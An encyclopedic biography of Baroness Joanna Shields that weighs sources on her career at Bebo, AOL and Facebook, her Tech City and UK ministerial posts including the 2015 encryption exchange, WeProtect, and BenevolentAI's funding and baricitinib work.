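# Baroness Joanna Shields: technology executive, UK minister and AI company chief

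## Who Joanna Shields is, and her years in technology companies from 1989 to 2012

Joanna Shields, Baroness Shields, is an American-British technology executive and a life peer, with a seat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and a title that her heirs cannot inherit. Born in Pennsylvania in 1962, she worked in technology companies for more than two decades before she entered government. From 2015 to 2017 she was Britain's first minister for internet safety, with the rank of Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the most junior for a minister. She then ran BenevolentAI, a London company that used AI to look for new drugs, and she now works on AI policy and child safety. Her career matters to debates on AI and online safety because she helped build the kind of social network that governments now try to regulate, and later helped shape the British government's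 response.

The evidence for her years in technology companies comes from press reports (many only a few paragraphs announcing an appointment), interviews, a list of past posts on Parliament's website, and biographies that she or her agents supplied. These sources mostly agree on where she worked but are less consistent on her titles and dates. None of them shows how much of a company's growth was due to her rather than to her colleagues or a rising market. Only the sale of the social network Bebo can be traced in a listed company's accounts.

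### From Silicon Valley to Google, 1989 to 2007

Shields earned her first degree at Pennsylvania State University and then an MBA at George Washington University, finishing in 1987. While studying, she worked for National Digital, a firm that sent pictures over telephone lines. "I remember thinking this is it," she said in an interview for Computer Weekly's *Most Influential Woman in UK IT 2013* (2013), and she drove west as soon as she had the MBA.

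Her first long post was at Electronics for Imaging in Foster City, California, whose controllers let offices print from their computers on colour copiers. She started there as a product manager in 1989, according to Business Insider. When she left in 1997, she was vice president for production systems, the title given in UK Parliament's *Baroness Shields*, the official list of her posts. She then became chief executive of Veon, which developed interactive video streaming in San Francisco, and stayed until Philips, the Dutch electronics group, bought it in 2000. SCAI's *Baroness Joanna Shields*, from the Singapore government's AI conference, credits her with making Veon "a leader" in its field but gives no revenue or customer figures to judge that by.

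From 2000 to 2002 she was vice president, international, at RealNetworks, the Seattle company behind RealPlayer, an early program for playing sound and video over the internet. She then spent three years as vice president and managing director of Decru, which made equipment for encrypting stored company data, and split her time between London and Palo Alto. London Speaker Bureau, an agency that represents her, leaves the Decru job out of its account of her career.

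Google hired her in 2005 for its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). When she left in January 2007, The Register, in *Bebo pinches Google MD* (2007), described her as managing director of strategic partnerships, responsible for deals such as Google's alliance with the broadcaster BSkyB. MediaPost, in *Bebo Hires Google Vet* (2007), added that she ran the region's syndication network and content partnerships for Google Video, Google Books and Google Earth. Parliament's list describes much the same job, covering AdSense (Google's system for placing advertisements on other people's websites), syndication and partnerships. In 2012, however, 10 Downing Street, in *Joanna Shields to lead Tech City Investment Organisation*, called her Google's managing director for all of EMEA and Russia. The narrower description is better because it dates from her departure and matches the parliamentary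 entry. London Speaker Bureau also credits her with "growing revenue to over US$ 1 billion" at Google, but doesn't specify whether that means revenue from partnerships or from everything Google sold in EMEA.

### Bebo

Michael and Xochi Birch launched the social network Bebo in 2005. Its users were mostly young, and it did far better in Britain than in the United States. Benchmark Capital, its main investor, approached Shields in late 2006, and Bebo announced her appointment in mid-January 2007. Some biographies date the move to 2006, probably because Benchmark approached her that year.

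Bebo had 28 staff and about 30 million users worldwide, and had recently been profitable, the Financial Times reported in *Bebo hires Google dealmaker* (2007). Nielsen NetRatings, which measured website audiences, ranked it second in Britain with 2.7 million monthly visitors, behind MySpace, then the largest social network, with 5.1 million. But Bebo claimed eight million active users in Britain. Shields told the Financial Times that she wanted partnerships with music and entertainment companies, and that "we have to make it a business opportunity as well."

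She joined Bebo as president, international, working from London and reporting to the chief executive, Michael Birch. Most later accounts, including her own in *About Joanna*, call her Bebo's chief executive. She may well have taken that title while there, since Marketing Mag used it in *Who's who in the Zoo* when Bebo recruited another Google manager. But the Los Angeles Times, in *AOL* (2008), still called her Bebo's president in April 2008.

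Shields planned to market Bebo to advertisers as something like a television channel. Agencies had little experience of buying space on social networks, but they understood programmes, and sponsoring a web series cost a fraction of television rates. Tubefilter, a trade site for online video, called her the "mastermind" of this strategy. Its first product was *KateModern*, a drama set in east London that ran on Bebo in short episodes from July 2007 to June 2008. The makers of *lonelygirl15*, a fictional video diary, produced this spin-off with Bebo, and Shields was one of the executive producers. Viewers could exchange messages with the characters and discuss the plot with each other, the writers and the actors.

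Bebo approved a production only when sponsors had already committed enough to make it profitable, Shields and AOL's president, Ron Grant, told a conference in April 2008, the Los Angeles Times reported. Television networks generally commission a show first and then look for advertisers. Bebo also launched Open Media in November 2007, which let media companies show their video to Bebo's users and earn money from it. Productmint, in *What Happened To Bebo?*, names CBS, MTV, the BBC and ESPN among the partners.

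Tubefilter put *KateModern*'s views at over 60 million, and London Speaker Bureau put them at 85 million. BAFTA's *Television Craft Nominations* (2008) lists three nominations for Bebo, one for *KateModern* as interactive content, one for the show's profile page and one for Bebo's open platform. None of them won. The interactive prizes went to *Skins*, *Spooks Interactive* and the BBC iPlayer, according to BAFTA's *2008 craft awards winners round up* (2008). Shields's biographies do not exaggerate the nominations, and SCAI counts only two. SCAI also credits her with "groundbreaking innovations" in original online video years before Netflix. Bebo was years ahead of Netflix's own series, though *lonelygirl15* came before both.

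Sources differ on how much Bebo grew under Shields. eWeek put it at 40 million users when it was sold in March 2008, a third more than when she arrived. London Speaker Bureau says she took it to 50 million in less than two years. If so, Bebo probably passed that mark after the sale. Outside estimates make this plausible but don't confirm it. The measurement firm comScore counted 22 million monthly visitors around the time of the purchase, according to MediaPost's *Bebo On The Block, AOL Calls Social Networking Market 'Challenging'*, and 26.9 million in April 2009, according to Vanacore (2010), in *AOL unloads social networking site Bebo*. These lower figures don't necessarily conflict with the user totals, because a monthly visitor is a stricter measure than a registered user.

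Gawker reported in *In Bebo, AOL landed what News Corp., Google, Yahoo and CBS didn't* that Bebo's revenue rose from $7 million in 2006 to $20 million in 2007, and its operating profit before depreciation from $3 million to $5 million. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, sales nearly tripled in Shields's first year. That is the best evidence that selling programmes to sponsors worked as a business, at least while advertisers were spending.

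### The sale to AOL

AOL, then the internet division of Time Warner, announced on 13 March 2008 that it would buy Bebo for $850 million in cash. Shields had led the search for a buyer. According to Gawker, she had first tried News Corp., Google, Yahoo and CBS, and Bebo had hoped for $1 billion. By Gawker's figures, AOL paid more than 42 times Bebo's annual revenue.

AOL already had about 40 million people on its instant messaging services, AIM and ICQ, and expected Bebo to double its reach and give its advertising arm, Platform A, a new audience. "We will be a social media powerhouse," said AOL's chief executive, Randy Falco. AOL's annual report for 2010 puts the final cost at $859.8 million, net of the cash that Bebo held. AOL booked $765.8 million of this, about 89%, as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that identifiable assets don't account for.

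Shields went with the business, as president of a new AOL division called People Networks, which put Bebo, AIM and ICQ under one management. She divided her time between New York and London. Much of the division's work was linking accounts across its services, as Andrews describes in *AOL's People Networks President Shields Stepping Down*. It also bought a start-up called Socialthing and used its technology for a "social inbox" that let people reach outside services without leaving Bebo or AOL. In 2009 Bebo released a timeline that showed the events of a user's life in order, well before Facebook released a feature with the same name.

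Tim Armstrong replaced Falco in 2009, and Shields left about two months later, after roughly 14 months at AOL. Armstrong told staff in a memo that she was "a start-up executive" at her core and would stay on as an adviser. Parliament's list gives her Bebo and AOL posts as a single entry ending in 2010, which is too late for the executive job. By September 2009 she was working with Elisabeth Murdoch, head of the television group Shine, on a venture to combine television with social media. The venture, named as ShineVu in MediaPost's *Facebook Snags Bebo Booster Joanna Shields*, is not on the parliamentary list.

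### What AOL got back

In April 2010 AOL said it would sell or close Bebo because it could not fund a turnaround. On 16 June it sold nearly all of Bebo's assets to Criterion Capital Partners, a Californian private equity firm. The two sides did not disclose the price. *What's next for Bebo* (Mangalindan, 2010) gives a reported $10 million, which is an estimate and may be too high. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Vanacore that AOL had probably got at least that much, but Tubefilter wrote that most reports put the price lower. *849 million reasons why Bebo was a mistake for AOL* (Om.co) later gave a range of $2.5 million to $10 million.

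AOL gained far more from the tax benefit of disposing of Bebo than from the sale price. It could treat its Bebo shares as worthless, so it recorded a tax benefit of $300.0 million and used $141.6 million of that to offset its taxes for 2010. After the tax benefit and the $10 million sale are subtracted from the purchase price, AOL's loss was roughly $550 million, not counting what Bebo earned or cost AOL between the purchase and the sale. AOL's accounts show a loss of only about $1.8 million on the sale itself because they compare the proceeds with the assets' book value at the time, not with what AOL paid in 2008.

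Bebo did no better under Criterion. It filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2013, and Michael Birch bought it back for $1 million, as TelecomTV reported in *Bebo sold back to its founder for US$1 million*.

Mangalindan reports that Armstrong called the purchase a mistake and a "major distraction". AOL's founder, Steve Case, said that buying for $850 million and selling for $10 million "doesn't seem like a winning strategy" (Los Angeles Times, *AOL sells social networking site Bebo to L.A. private equity firm*, 2010). Om.co called the deal "a disaster on many fronts" and blamed Falco. Most criticism of the deal has been aimed at the buyer, and some critics have admired the seller. Advanced Television, in *Remember Bebo?* (2011), called Shields "brilliant" for getting such a price for "a business already in decline".

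That last phrase is doubtful. The columnist's main evidence was that his own children and their friends had moved to Facebook, whereas comScore's estimates suggest that Bebo's worldwide audience was still growing into 2009. It then fell from 26.9 million visitors in April 2009 to 12.6 million a year later, a period that Shields spent almost entirely outside the company. Adam Levin, who ran Bebo for Criterion, told Mangalindan that AOL had stopped adding features and kept only enough staff to maintain the site. He had an obvious interest in blaming the previous owner, but the timing fits his account. The recession also cut the advertising that Bebo's shows depended on, and Miles Beckett, a producer of *KateModern*, said the series ended for lack of it. Andrews, writing as Shields left AOL, found the price hard to justify but thought the plan to run social features through all of AOL's services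 was at least plausible.

Shields gave her own explanation at a Facebook event for developers, saying that she could not carry out many of her ambitions for Bebo "because the platform wasn't stable". Tubefilter also reported that Bebo had more server downtime than any other social network when AOL sold it. Shields added that the aim from the start had been to sell to a larger company, and that "you do different things when you're meant to sell a business". The Birches reportedly made nearly $600 million, so by that standard she did her job very well. But her account also means that the people preparing Bebo for sale were not building it to last, and she then ran it for 14 months.

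### Facebook

Shields joined Facebook in the spring of 2010. *Facebook exec checks out to front Tech City* (City A.M.) gives the month as April and reports that Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, recruited her. *AOL to sell or shut down social networking service Bebo* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) described her as newly arrived that month, and Parliament's list also gives 2010. Business Insider gives 2009, but in September of that year she was setting up the venture with Murdoch.

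Shields joined Facebook as vice president of sales and business development for EMEA, working with advertisers and partners. A spokesperson told ClickZ, for *Joanna Shields Takes Over Facebook's European Sales*, that she would manage the growing sales and business development teams in Europe from the London office. She took over from Blake Chandlee, who had established the company's business in the region and was moving to emerging markets. In Marketing Week's *Former Bebo CEO Joanna Shields joins Facebook*, she praised the company's "culture of authentic identity" and said that it was "redefining marketing". She later drew on her time there in much more critical remarks about social media and data. By 2012 she was vice president and managing director for the region.

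London Speaker Bureau says she was responsible for building Facebook's largest team outside the United States, but gives no headcount or revenue. Even firm numbers would be hard to credit to one manager, because Facebook was already growing very fast when she joined. Its American audience rose from 67.5 million to 121.8 million in the year to April 2010, according to comScore figures in Vanacore's report. She was still at Facebook in October 2012, when the government named her as the next head of Tech City, its programme for London's technology companies.

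## Government posts and WeProtect from 2012 to 2018

Shields left Facebook to become chief executive of the Tech City Investment Organisation in January 2013. Prime Minister David Cameron had launched Tech City in November 2010 to turn the area around Shoreditch and Old Street in east London into a rival to Silicon Valley. The government's announcement, *PM announces East London Tech City*, lists Google, Intel and Facebook, where Shields then worked, among the companies that backed the plan. The area already had about 2,800 technology firms and had been growing for years without government help, according to Nathan's (2019) evaluation of the programme, *Does Light Touch Cluster Policy Work?*

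The government set up the organisation in April 2011 inside UK Trade & Investment, the department that promoted exports and foreign investment. 10 Downing Street listed the organisation's tasks as attracting foreign companies, helping overseas venture capital funds find British start-ups, and raising the area's profile abroad. Shields also joined the government's Business Ambassadors, an unpaid network that helps smaller firms trade abroad. On the *Government service* page of her website, she shortens this to "UK Ambassador for Digital Industries", which a reader could mistake for a diplomatic post.

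Parliament lists her as Tech City's chairman and chief executive from 2012 to 2014, but 2012 is only when the government announced the job. Davies (2014), in *Tech City CEO Joanna Shields steps down*, reported that Gerard Grech would take over as chief executive on 3 February 2014, while she stayed as unpaid chairman and joined the board of the London Stock Exchange. She was still chair that August, according to GOV.UK, and gave up the role when she became a minister in May 2015, according to Silicon UK's *Government Appoints Joanna Shields As Internet Security Minister*. She ran Tech City for about 13 months and remained chairman for roughly another 15.

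### Future Fifty and what Tech City achieved

The main new programme during her time as chief executive was Future Fifty, which the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced on 25 April 2013. It offered 50 fast-growing companies mentoring, events, and help with immigration, exports and trade, which the government called a "concierge-style service" in *Chancellor backs entrepreneurs and investors at Tech City* (2013). The programme was open to companies across the country, but Tech City News' *London dominates the Future Fifty* (2013) reported that 16 of the first 25 were in London and another five had offices there. Early members included the property website Zoopla and the taxi app Hailo. Tech Nation's *Future Fifty 8.0 Cohort Announcement* (2020) shows that BenevolentAI joined in 2020, when Shields was its chief executive.

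The government later paid two consultancies to find out whether the support had worked. Companies told the first, SQW, that they valued the contacts, publicity and access to government (*Tech City UK Impact Evaluation*, 2017). Few could attribute extra sales or staff to the programmes, and those in Future Fifty were the least able to. The few that could were growing so fast that SQW still estimated the benefit of Future Fifty and two sister schemes at £11 million, against costs of £1.91 million. SQW attached a strong "health warning" to this ratio of 5.8 to 1 because it rested on so few companies.

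Frontier Economics' *Tech Nation Impact Evaluation* (2020) used a better method. It estimated how likely each firm was to join one of the schemes, given its size, age, sector and past growth, and compared the firms that joined with the most similar ones that did not. After one year, employment had grown by 41% at the supported firms and 24% in the comparison group. After two years, the figures were 66% and 33%. Adjusted for the comparison group's growth, supported firms were 14% larger after one year and 25% larger after two. By the third year the gap was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was small.

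Even this estimate may overstate the benefit, because Future Fifty chose companies that looked likely to grow, and its selectors probably knew things about them that the matching could not account for. The estimate also pools Future Fifty with two schemes that started in 2015, after Shields had stepped down as chief executive.

Nathan compared the whole neighbourhood, defined as the area within a kilometre of the Old Street roundabout, with a "synthetic" version built from data on other parts of London. Hardware and software businesses had 27% more workplaces and 44% more jobs than in the synthetic version, a gain of 1,167 jobs. Digital content businesses, such as advertising, design and media firms, had 7.9% more workplaces, and their revenue per worker rose by 13.9%. Revenue per worker seems to have fallen slightly at the hardware and software firms, and Nathan wrote in a summary for the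 London School of Economics that the policy had "overheated the ecosystem" for them.

He also found that most of these changes began before the policy, after the press discovered "Silicon Roundabout" in 2008, and that the yearly changes were larger in 2008–10 than in 2011–17. British-owned firms accounted for most of the new arrivals, although attracting foreign investment was one of the organisation's main tasks. Tech City probably made an existing cluster somewhat bigger and more crowded. Shields ran it for only a small part of the period that Nathan studied, so his results are weak evidence of her performance.

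### Honours, the peerage and the adviser's post

Shields received an OBE, a mid-ranking British honour, in the 2014 New Year list. According to ITPro's *ARM, Ofcom and Tech City chiefs make New Year Honours List*, it was for services to digital industries and voluntary service to young people. That summer she became Cameron's adviser on the digital economy. Tech City News' *Joanna Shields becomes PM's Digital Economy Adviser* (2014) described the job as unpaid, with advice given "ad hoc". Her website in one place calls her a "Special Advisor", which in British government normally means a salaried political appointee working for a minister.

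On 8 August 2014 the government named her as a Conservative working peer, someone a party nominates to take a regular part in the work of the House of Lords. An independent commission vets nominees for propriety but leaves the parties to judge their suitability (*Working peerages announced*, 2014). She became Baroness Shields, of Maida Vale in the City of Westminster, on 16 September 2014, according to the official notice in The Gazette, *Crown Office* (2014). By convention British ministers sit in one of the two Houses of Parliament, so the peerage also allowed Cameron to make her a minister without her having to win an election.

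### Her ministerial posts

Cameron did so on 13 May 2015, six days after the Conservatives won the general election. GOV.UK and UK Parliament together give these dates:

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, Department for Culture, Media and Sport | 13 May 2015 to December 2016 |
| Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, Home Office | 3 December 2015 to 15 June 2017 |
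| Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Crime and Harms | From December 2016 |
| Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Safety | September 2017 to February 2018 |

All of these posts were unpaid. Cameron added the Home Office because her brief covered terrorist and extremist material as well as child safety, according to *Ministerial appointment* (2015). Theresa May kept her in both jobs on becoming prime minister in July 2016. Some biographies say that May reappointed her, but Parliament's dates show no break in either job.

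GOV.UK announced on 16 December 2016 that Shields would leave the Culture department, in *Baroness Shields appointed as the PM's Special Representative* (2016), and Parliament dates the end of the post to 21 December. Hansard, the official report of what is said in Parliament, still listed her under both departments in March 2017, which was out of date.

Parliament's biography also combines the two special representative titles into one post from 2016 to 2018, while her GOV.UK biography, *Baroness Shields OBE*, treats them as separate appointments. She received the first while a minister and the second three months after leaving the Home Office. The second job was in the Cabinet Office and involved representing Britain abroad, encouraging internet companies to act voluntarily and persuading large platforms to help smaller ones, according to *Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet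 Safety* (2017).

As Parliamentary Under Secretary of State for Internet Safety and Security, Shields had a brief much wider than her powers. She was responsible for removing extremist content from the internet, protecting children from abuse and bullying, and promoting "safe, open access" for everyone. But a minister of her rank works under a Secretary of State, who decides the department's policy and holds its legal powers. She could develop proposals, speak for the government in the Lords and negotiate with companies. Britain had no regulator for social networks at the time, so companies that refused her requests risked little beyond bad publicity.

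Her best-documented work with the companies therefore relied on their voluntary cooperation. As co-chair of the UK Council for Child Internet Safety, she helped produce a guide for social media firms on making their services "safe by design". When Baroness Howe of Idlicote, a crossbench peer who campaigned on online safety, pressed her about abuse on social media, Shields agreed that companies should take responsibility but pointed to the "significant complexity" of regulating services based mostly overseas. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* reproduces the exchange from Hansard.

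### The encryption exchange of 27 October 2015

Shields's most disputed statement as a minister was about end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message, not the company carrying it. Cameron had said several times that there should be no means of communication "we cannot read". In the Lords on 27 October 2015, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger asked for the government's view of the case for the strongest encryption with no back door. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2015) has the full exchange.

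Shields replied that the government recognised the essential role of strong encryption and did not advocate or require back-door keys, which "threaten the integrity of the internet itself". She added that the law already required companies to be able to give targeted access to a suspect's communications under a warrant.

Strasburger said he was reassured about her but not about Cameron, whose promise could "only mean weakening encryption". Shields answered that the Prime Minister "did not advocate banning encryption". She said he was concerned that companies were building end-to-end encrypted services and "not retaining the keys". The government wanted companies to be able to access messages on their own networks when presented with a warrant.

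Lord West of Spithead, a Labour peer, then raised the use of WhatsApp by Islamic State. Shields called the spread of end-to-end encrypted applications "alarming" and said it was essential that the companies behind them could decrypt messages for law enforcement "in extremis". A few minutes later Lord Clement-Jones, another Liberal Democrat, asked whether she could "absolutely confirm" that forthcoming legislation would not weaken encryption or provide back doors to it. She replied, "I can confirm that there is no intention to do that."

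The Home Office published its draft Investigatory Powers Bill eight days later. The bill let a Secretary of State serve a "technical capability notice" on a communications company, which could require the company to remove "electronic protection" it had applied to messages or data. SC Magazine's *IP Bill* pointed out that the wording seemed to cover any encryption, presumably including end-to-end.

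Ministers other than Shields defended this power in the Lords, most prominently Earl Howe, a defence minister. In July 2016 he said that companies might have to "develop and maintain a technical capability to remove encryption", according to ISPreview's *Confusion as Defence Minister Calls for Ban of End-to-End Encryption* (2016). He called amendments to limit the power "irresponsible", because they would stop the government from ordering companies to decrypt the messages of "criminals, terrorists and foreign spies".

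Critics of the bill thought this incompatible with what Shields had promised. A company that offers true end-to-end encryption has no key to hand over, so it can obey an order to decrypt only by changing its product, which could weaken it for all its users, including those not named in any warrant. One amendment that Howe opposed would have required a company to decrypt only where it already could. Its supporters argued that the bill as drafted would force firms to build a capability they did not have, according to Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2016). ITPro's *Investigatory Powers bill's security backdoors 'won't make iPhone illegal'* reported that Strasburger also considered the power incompatible with end-to-end encryption.

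The government's defence was that a back door is a built-in weakness or a master key, so a company that decrypts a suspect's messages itself in response to a warrant has not created one. Ministers could also say, as Shields had, that the duty was not new. If the law applied only to companies that had kept their keys, any company could put its users' messages beyond the reach of a warrant by deleting its keys.

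Ministers also cited safeguards, chiefly that they would have to consider whether a demand was technically feasible. Lord Paddick, a Liberal Democrat, anticipated this argument in October 2016 when he proposed an amendment that came from Apple. According to Parallel Parliament, he wanted explicit protection for end-to-end encryption so that it would not depend on a minister's view of feasibility.

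The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 kept the power. Under the Act, the Secretary of State must consider feasibility and cost, and a senior judge acting as a judicial commissioner must approve each notice. TheyWorkForYou's *Maintenance of technical capability* records that Keir Starmer, then a Labour home affairs spokesman, lost a committee vote on judicial approval by nine to seven. The government later accepted the principle.

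Shields's assurance is therefore accurate only if "back door" has the government's narrow meaning. Her answer is harder to defend on weakening encryption, which Clement-Jones had also asked about. A law that can make a company keep the means to read its users' messages does weaken end-to-end encryption in any ordinary sense, and she had just told Lord West that companies should have those means. In her favour, she was then only a culture minister and had not yet joined the department responsible for the bill, so she may not have known its details.

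### Age checks and extremist content

Shields had more direct influence over age checks for pornography. The Conservatives had promised these in their 2015 manifesto, and GOV.UK credits her with leading work on the legislative proposals. She first addressed the wider subject of online safety in the Lords in July 2015, when Baroness Howe introduced a private member's bill on it. Shields praised Howe's campaigning and called online safety "a major priority for the Government", according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill [HL] Debate* (2015). The government later put its own age-check proposals into the Digital Economy Bill.

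Shields had left the Culture department by early 2017, when the Lords examined that bill in detail, and other ministers were responsible for it. It became law that April and required commercial pornography sites to check that their British users were adults. After repeated delays, the government abandoned the scheme in October 2019 without bringing it into force. Parliament revived the idea in the Online Safety Act 2023, which has required sites to carry out effective age checks since July 2025. Shields helped put age checks on the government's agenda, but other ministers took the 2023 act through Parliament. She has since returned to the problem with AgeKey, a reusable proof of age.

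In her last months as a minister, she also told the Lords about a planned internet safety strategy, with a Green Paper (a consultation document) due before the summer of 2017. The election delayed the Green Paper until that October, when she was no longer a minister. The Green Paper began the process that led to the 2023 Act.

According to GOV.UK, Shields led Home Office projects on extremist material and on how terrorist propaganda spreads across networks. Her website says she led cross-government work on "pioneering AI and ML [machine learning] tools" against extremism. The official announcement supports her leadership of the projects but doesn't mention AI. In February 2018, eight months after she had left the department, the Home Office unveiled software for detecting Islamic State videos. She may have had a part in its origins, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

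### WeProtect

WeProtect, an international alliance against online child sexual abuse, has lasted longer than any other initiative from Shields's years in government. It is now called the WeProtect Global Alliance, and UK Parliament lists her as its founder and as a board member from 2014. She had already led a British-American taskforce on the subject, according to Silicon UK. Cameron hosted the first WeProtect summit in London in December 2014, where governments, technology companies and charities agreed to act together. A second summit followed in Abu Dhabi in November 2015.

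Much of WeProtect's size came from its 2016 merger with the Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online, which the European Commission and the US Justice Department had set up in 2012. Nearly 50 countries joined that alliance at the start. According to GOV.UK, WeProtect had "more than 70 member countries, leading NGOs and charities" by December 2016. Shields deserves credit for founding WeProtect and promoting the combined alliance, but American and European officials had recruited many of its governments before WeProtect existed.

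The alliance's main practical tool is the Model National Response, a checklist of 21 capabilities that a country needs to prevent and deal with online abuse. A government is supposed to put someone in charge, pass adequate laws and train specialist police and prosecutors, who should have access to databases of known abuse images. It should also support and compensate victims, and provide a hotline for reporting material and a procedure for removing it. Other items cover education, treatment for offenders and responsible reporting by the press. Governments can use the checklist to identify what their country lacks, but it is not binding, and adopting it does not show that fewer children come to harm.

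Shields stayed on WeProtect's board when she became special representative in 2017, and according to GOV.UK, that job included supporting the alliance's expansion. The Home Office provided the alliance's secretariat in the early years, and in 2020 the alliance became an independent organisation with its own staff. More than 100 governments have now joined, as well as companies and charities. The alliance publishes regular assessments of the threat to children online. In its 2023 assessment, it warned that offenders had begun to use generative AI to produce abuse images. This danger barely existed when Shields founded WeProtect, and she now campaigns on it.

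## BenevolentAI from 2018 to 2023

Shields became chief executive of BenevolentAI in May 2018, three months after her last government post ended. Ken Mulvany, who had founded the London company in 2013 as Stratified Medical, became chairman when she arrived. She had worked in technology companies for many years but had never run a drug company. By then BenevolentAI claimed to have built a "bioscience machine brain" for finding medicines, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI pivots back to 'TechBio' roots, causing more layoffs*.

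The technology behind that phrase was a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about genes, diseases and drugs. A review partly written by company staff, *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* (Richardson, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), describes how it works. Software extracts facts from published papers and combines them with dozens of existing databases. Algorithms then estimate how reliable each link is and suggest missing links. Scientists search the graph for a target (a protein that a drug could act on to treat a disease) or for an existing drug that might treat a different disease.

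After that, the work is ordinary drug development. Chemists design a molecule, biologists test it in cells and animals, and doctors test it in patients. A promising link in a graph does not replace these steps. A drug's targets can lie close to a disease in a biological network without the drug having the right effect at a dose patients can take (Hazra and Anandaram, 2026, *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*).

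### Funding and the "£2 billion" claim

BenevolentAI reached its highest known valuation just before Shields joined. In April 2018 it raised £80 million, or $115 million, from investors including fund manager Neil Woodford's firm. Covington, the law firm that advised on the deal, put its value before the investment at £1.4 billion. Citeline's *BenevolentAI Scoops $115M For AI Drug Development* gave it as $2 billion.

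In June 2019 Woodford froze his main fund, Equity Income, because investors were asking for their money back faster than he could sell its holdings. BenevolentAI made up about 4.5% of that fund and nearly 10% of his Patient Capital Trust, according to City AM's *Benevolent AI's valuation halves to $1bn in further blow for Neil Woodford*. That September Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, bought a minority stake in BenevolentAI for $90 million, at a reported valuation of $1 billion (£800 million). Woodford was reportedly preparing to auction his own stake to raise cash, according to Endpoints News' *BenevolentAI draws $90M from Temasek amid reports of halved valuation*.

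The lower price may reflect Woodford's troubles as much as the company's prospects, because a new investor can bargain hard when a large shareholder needs to sell. But Woodford's firm had also invested at the earlier price, which may have been too high.

In April 2022 BenevolentAI listed on the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with Odyssey Acquisition, a SPAC (a listed shell company that raises money to merge with a private firm). The deal valued the combined company at up to €1.5 billion, or about £1.3 billion, according to Tech.eu's *London's BenevolentAI lists on Euronext Amsterdam to boost drug discovery in Europe*. The figure was a maximum because SPAC investors can take their money back before the merger. BenevolentAI (2022) put the gross proceeds at €225 million.

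Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI makes deep cuts after midphase flop* reported that the shares fell by 79% in the year to May 2023. By December 2024, more than a year after Shields had left, they traded at €0.71 and the company was worth about €99 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Mulvany hits the reset button at BenevolentAI*. That was about 93% below the top valuation at the listing.

Some speaker biographies say that Shields built BenevolentAI into a £2 billion company. This is probably a mistake for the $2 billion valuation of April 2018, which the company reached before she took over. No valuation reported while she was chief executive reached $2 billion. She can fairly claim to have raised more than $300 million from Temasek and the listing.

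### Baricitinib

The company's best-known success was a new use for baricitinib, an arthritis pill that Eli Lilly already sold. In January 2020 BenevolentAI's scientists added what was known about the new coronavirus to the knowledge graph. Because the graph mainly covered human biology, they looked for human proteins that the virus used rather than viral proteins.

A cluster of linked proteins suggested that the virus entered cells through endocytosis, in which a cell folds its outer membrane inwards and takes in what is attached to it. Enzymes called AAK1 and GAK help control this process. The scientists therefore searched for approved drugs that might block both such enzymes and the Janus kinases (JAKs), which pass on the signals that drive inflammation. A drug that blocked both might hinder the virus's entry and calm the immune overreaction that was killing patients.

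The search produced three candidates: baricitinib, ruxolitinib and fedratinib. At normal doses, only baricitinib was likely to reach a high enough concentration in the blood to affect viral entry. The company's scientists and a colleague at Imperial College London published the proposal in *The Lancet* in early February 2020.

Three large randomised trials then tested the drug in hospital patients:

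| Trial | Patients | Deaths within 28 days with baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

In ACTT-2, a trial run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in 2020, every patient received the antiviral drug remdesivir and either baricitinib or a placebo. Patients on baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight on the placebo. Those who needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilator mask benefited much more, recovering in 10 days instead of 18. The trial was too small to show whether the difference in deaths was real.

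Eli Lilly's own trial, COV-BARRIER, compared baricitinib with a placebo in patients receiving standard care, which for most included steroids. The trial missed its main goal. Of the patients on baricitinib, 27.8% died or came to need much more help with breathing, compared with 30.5% on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall in deaths was large, but it needed confirmation because it was a secondary result in a trial that had missed its main goal.

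The RECOVERY trial, led by the University of Oxford, provided that confirmation in 2022. It compared usual care with usual care plus baricitinib, and about 95% of its patients were also taking steroids. The trial had no placebo, but knowing who took the drug could hardly bias a count of deaths. Baricitinib cut the death rate by 13%, much less than in COV-BARRIER. When the researchers combined RECOVERY with eight earlier trials, the reduction was about a fifth.

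These results support the anti-inflammatory half of the prediction. An antiviral should help most in the first days of an infection, but ACTT-2 found the clearest benefit in patients who were already very ill, a stage at which inflammation does much of the damage. Richardson and colleagues themselves write that the only drugs shown to reduce deaths in randomised trials of hospital patients were anti-inflammatories. For the antiviral half, they cite laboratory work in which baricitinib reduced infection of human liver cells. None of the three trials was designed to show whether the drug also reduced infection in patients.

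This matters for judging the AI because the original *Lancet* letter presented the search mainly as one for drugs that might block infection. The anti-inflammatory idea was easier to reach without a knowledge graph, and doctors in Wuhan began testing ruxolitinib, another JAK inhibitor, that same February. BenevolentAI still deserves credit for identifying a useful drug within weeks and arguing for it early.

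The company has since overstated the achievement. BenevolentAI (2024) lists "identifying a previously unknown disease mechanism that led to an FDA-approved drug" among its successes. The FDA, the US drug regulator, had already approved baricitinib for arthritis in 2018. It authorised emergency use against Covid in November 2020 and fully approved that use in May 2022. BenevolentAI gained publicity from the drug but no sales, because it belonged to others.

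### BEN-2293

BEN-2293 was a harder test because BenevolentAI had designed the drug itself. It was an ointment for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, and blocked three related receptors, TrkA, TrkB and TrkC. The company hoped this would reduce itch and inflammation.

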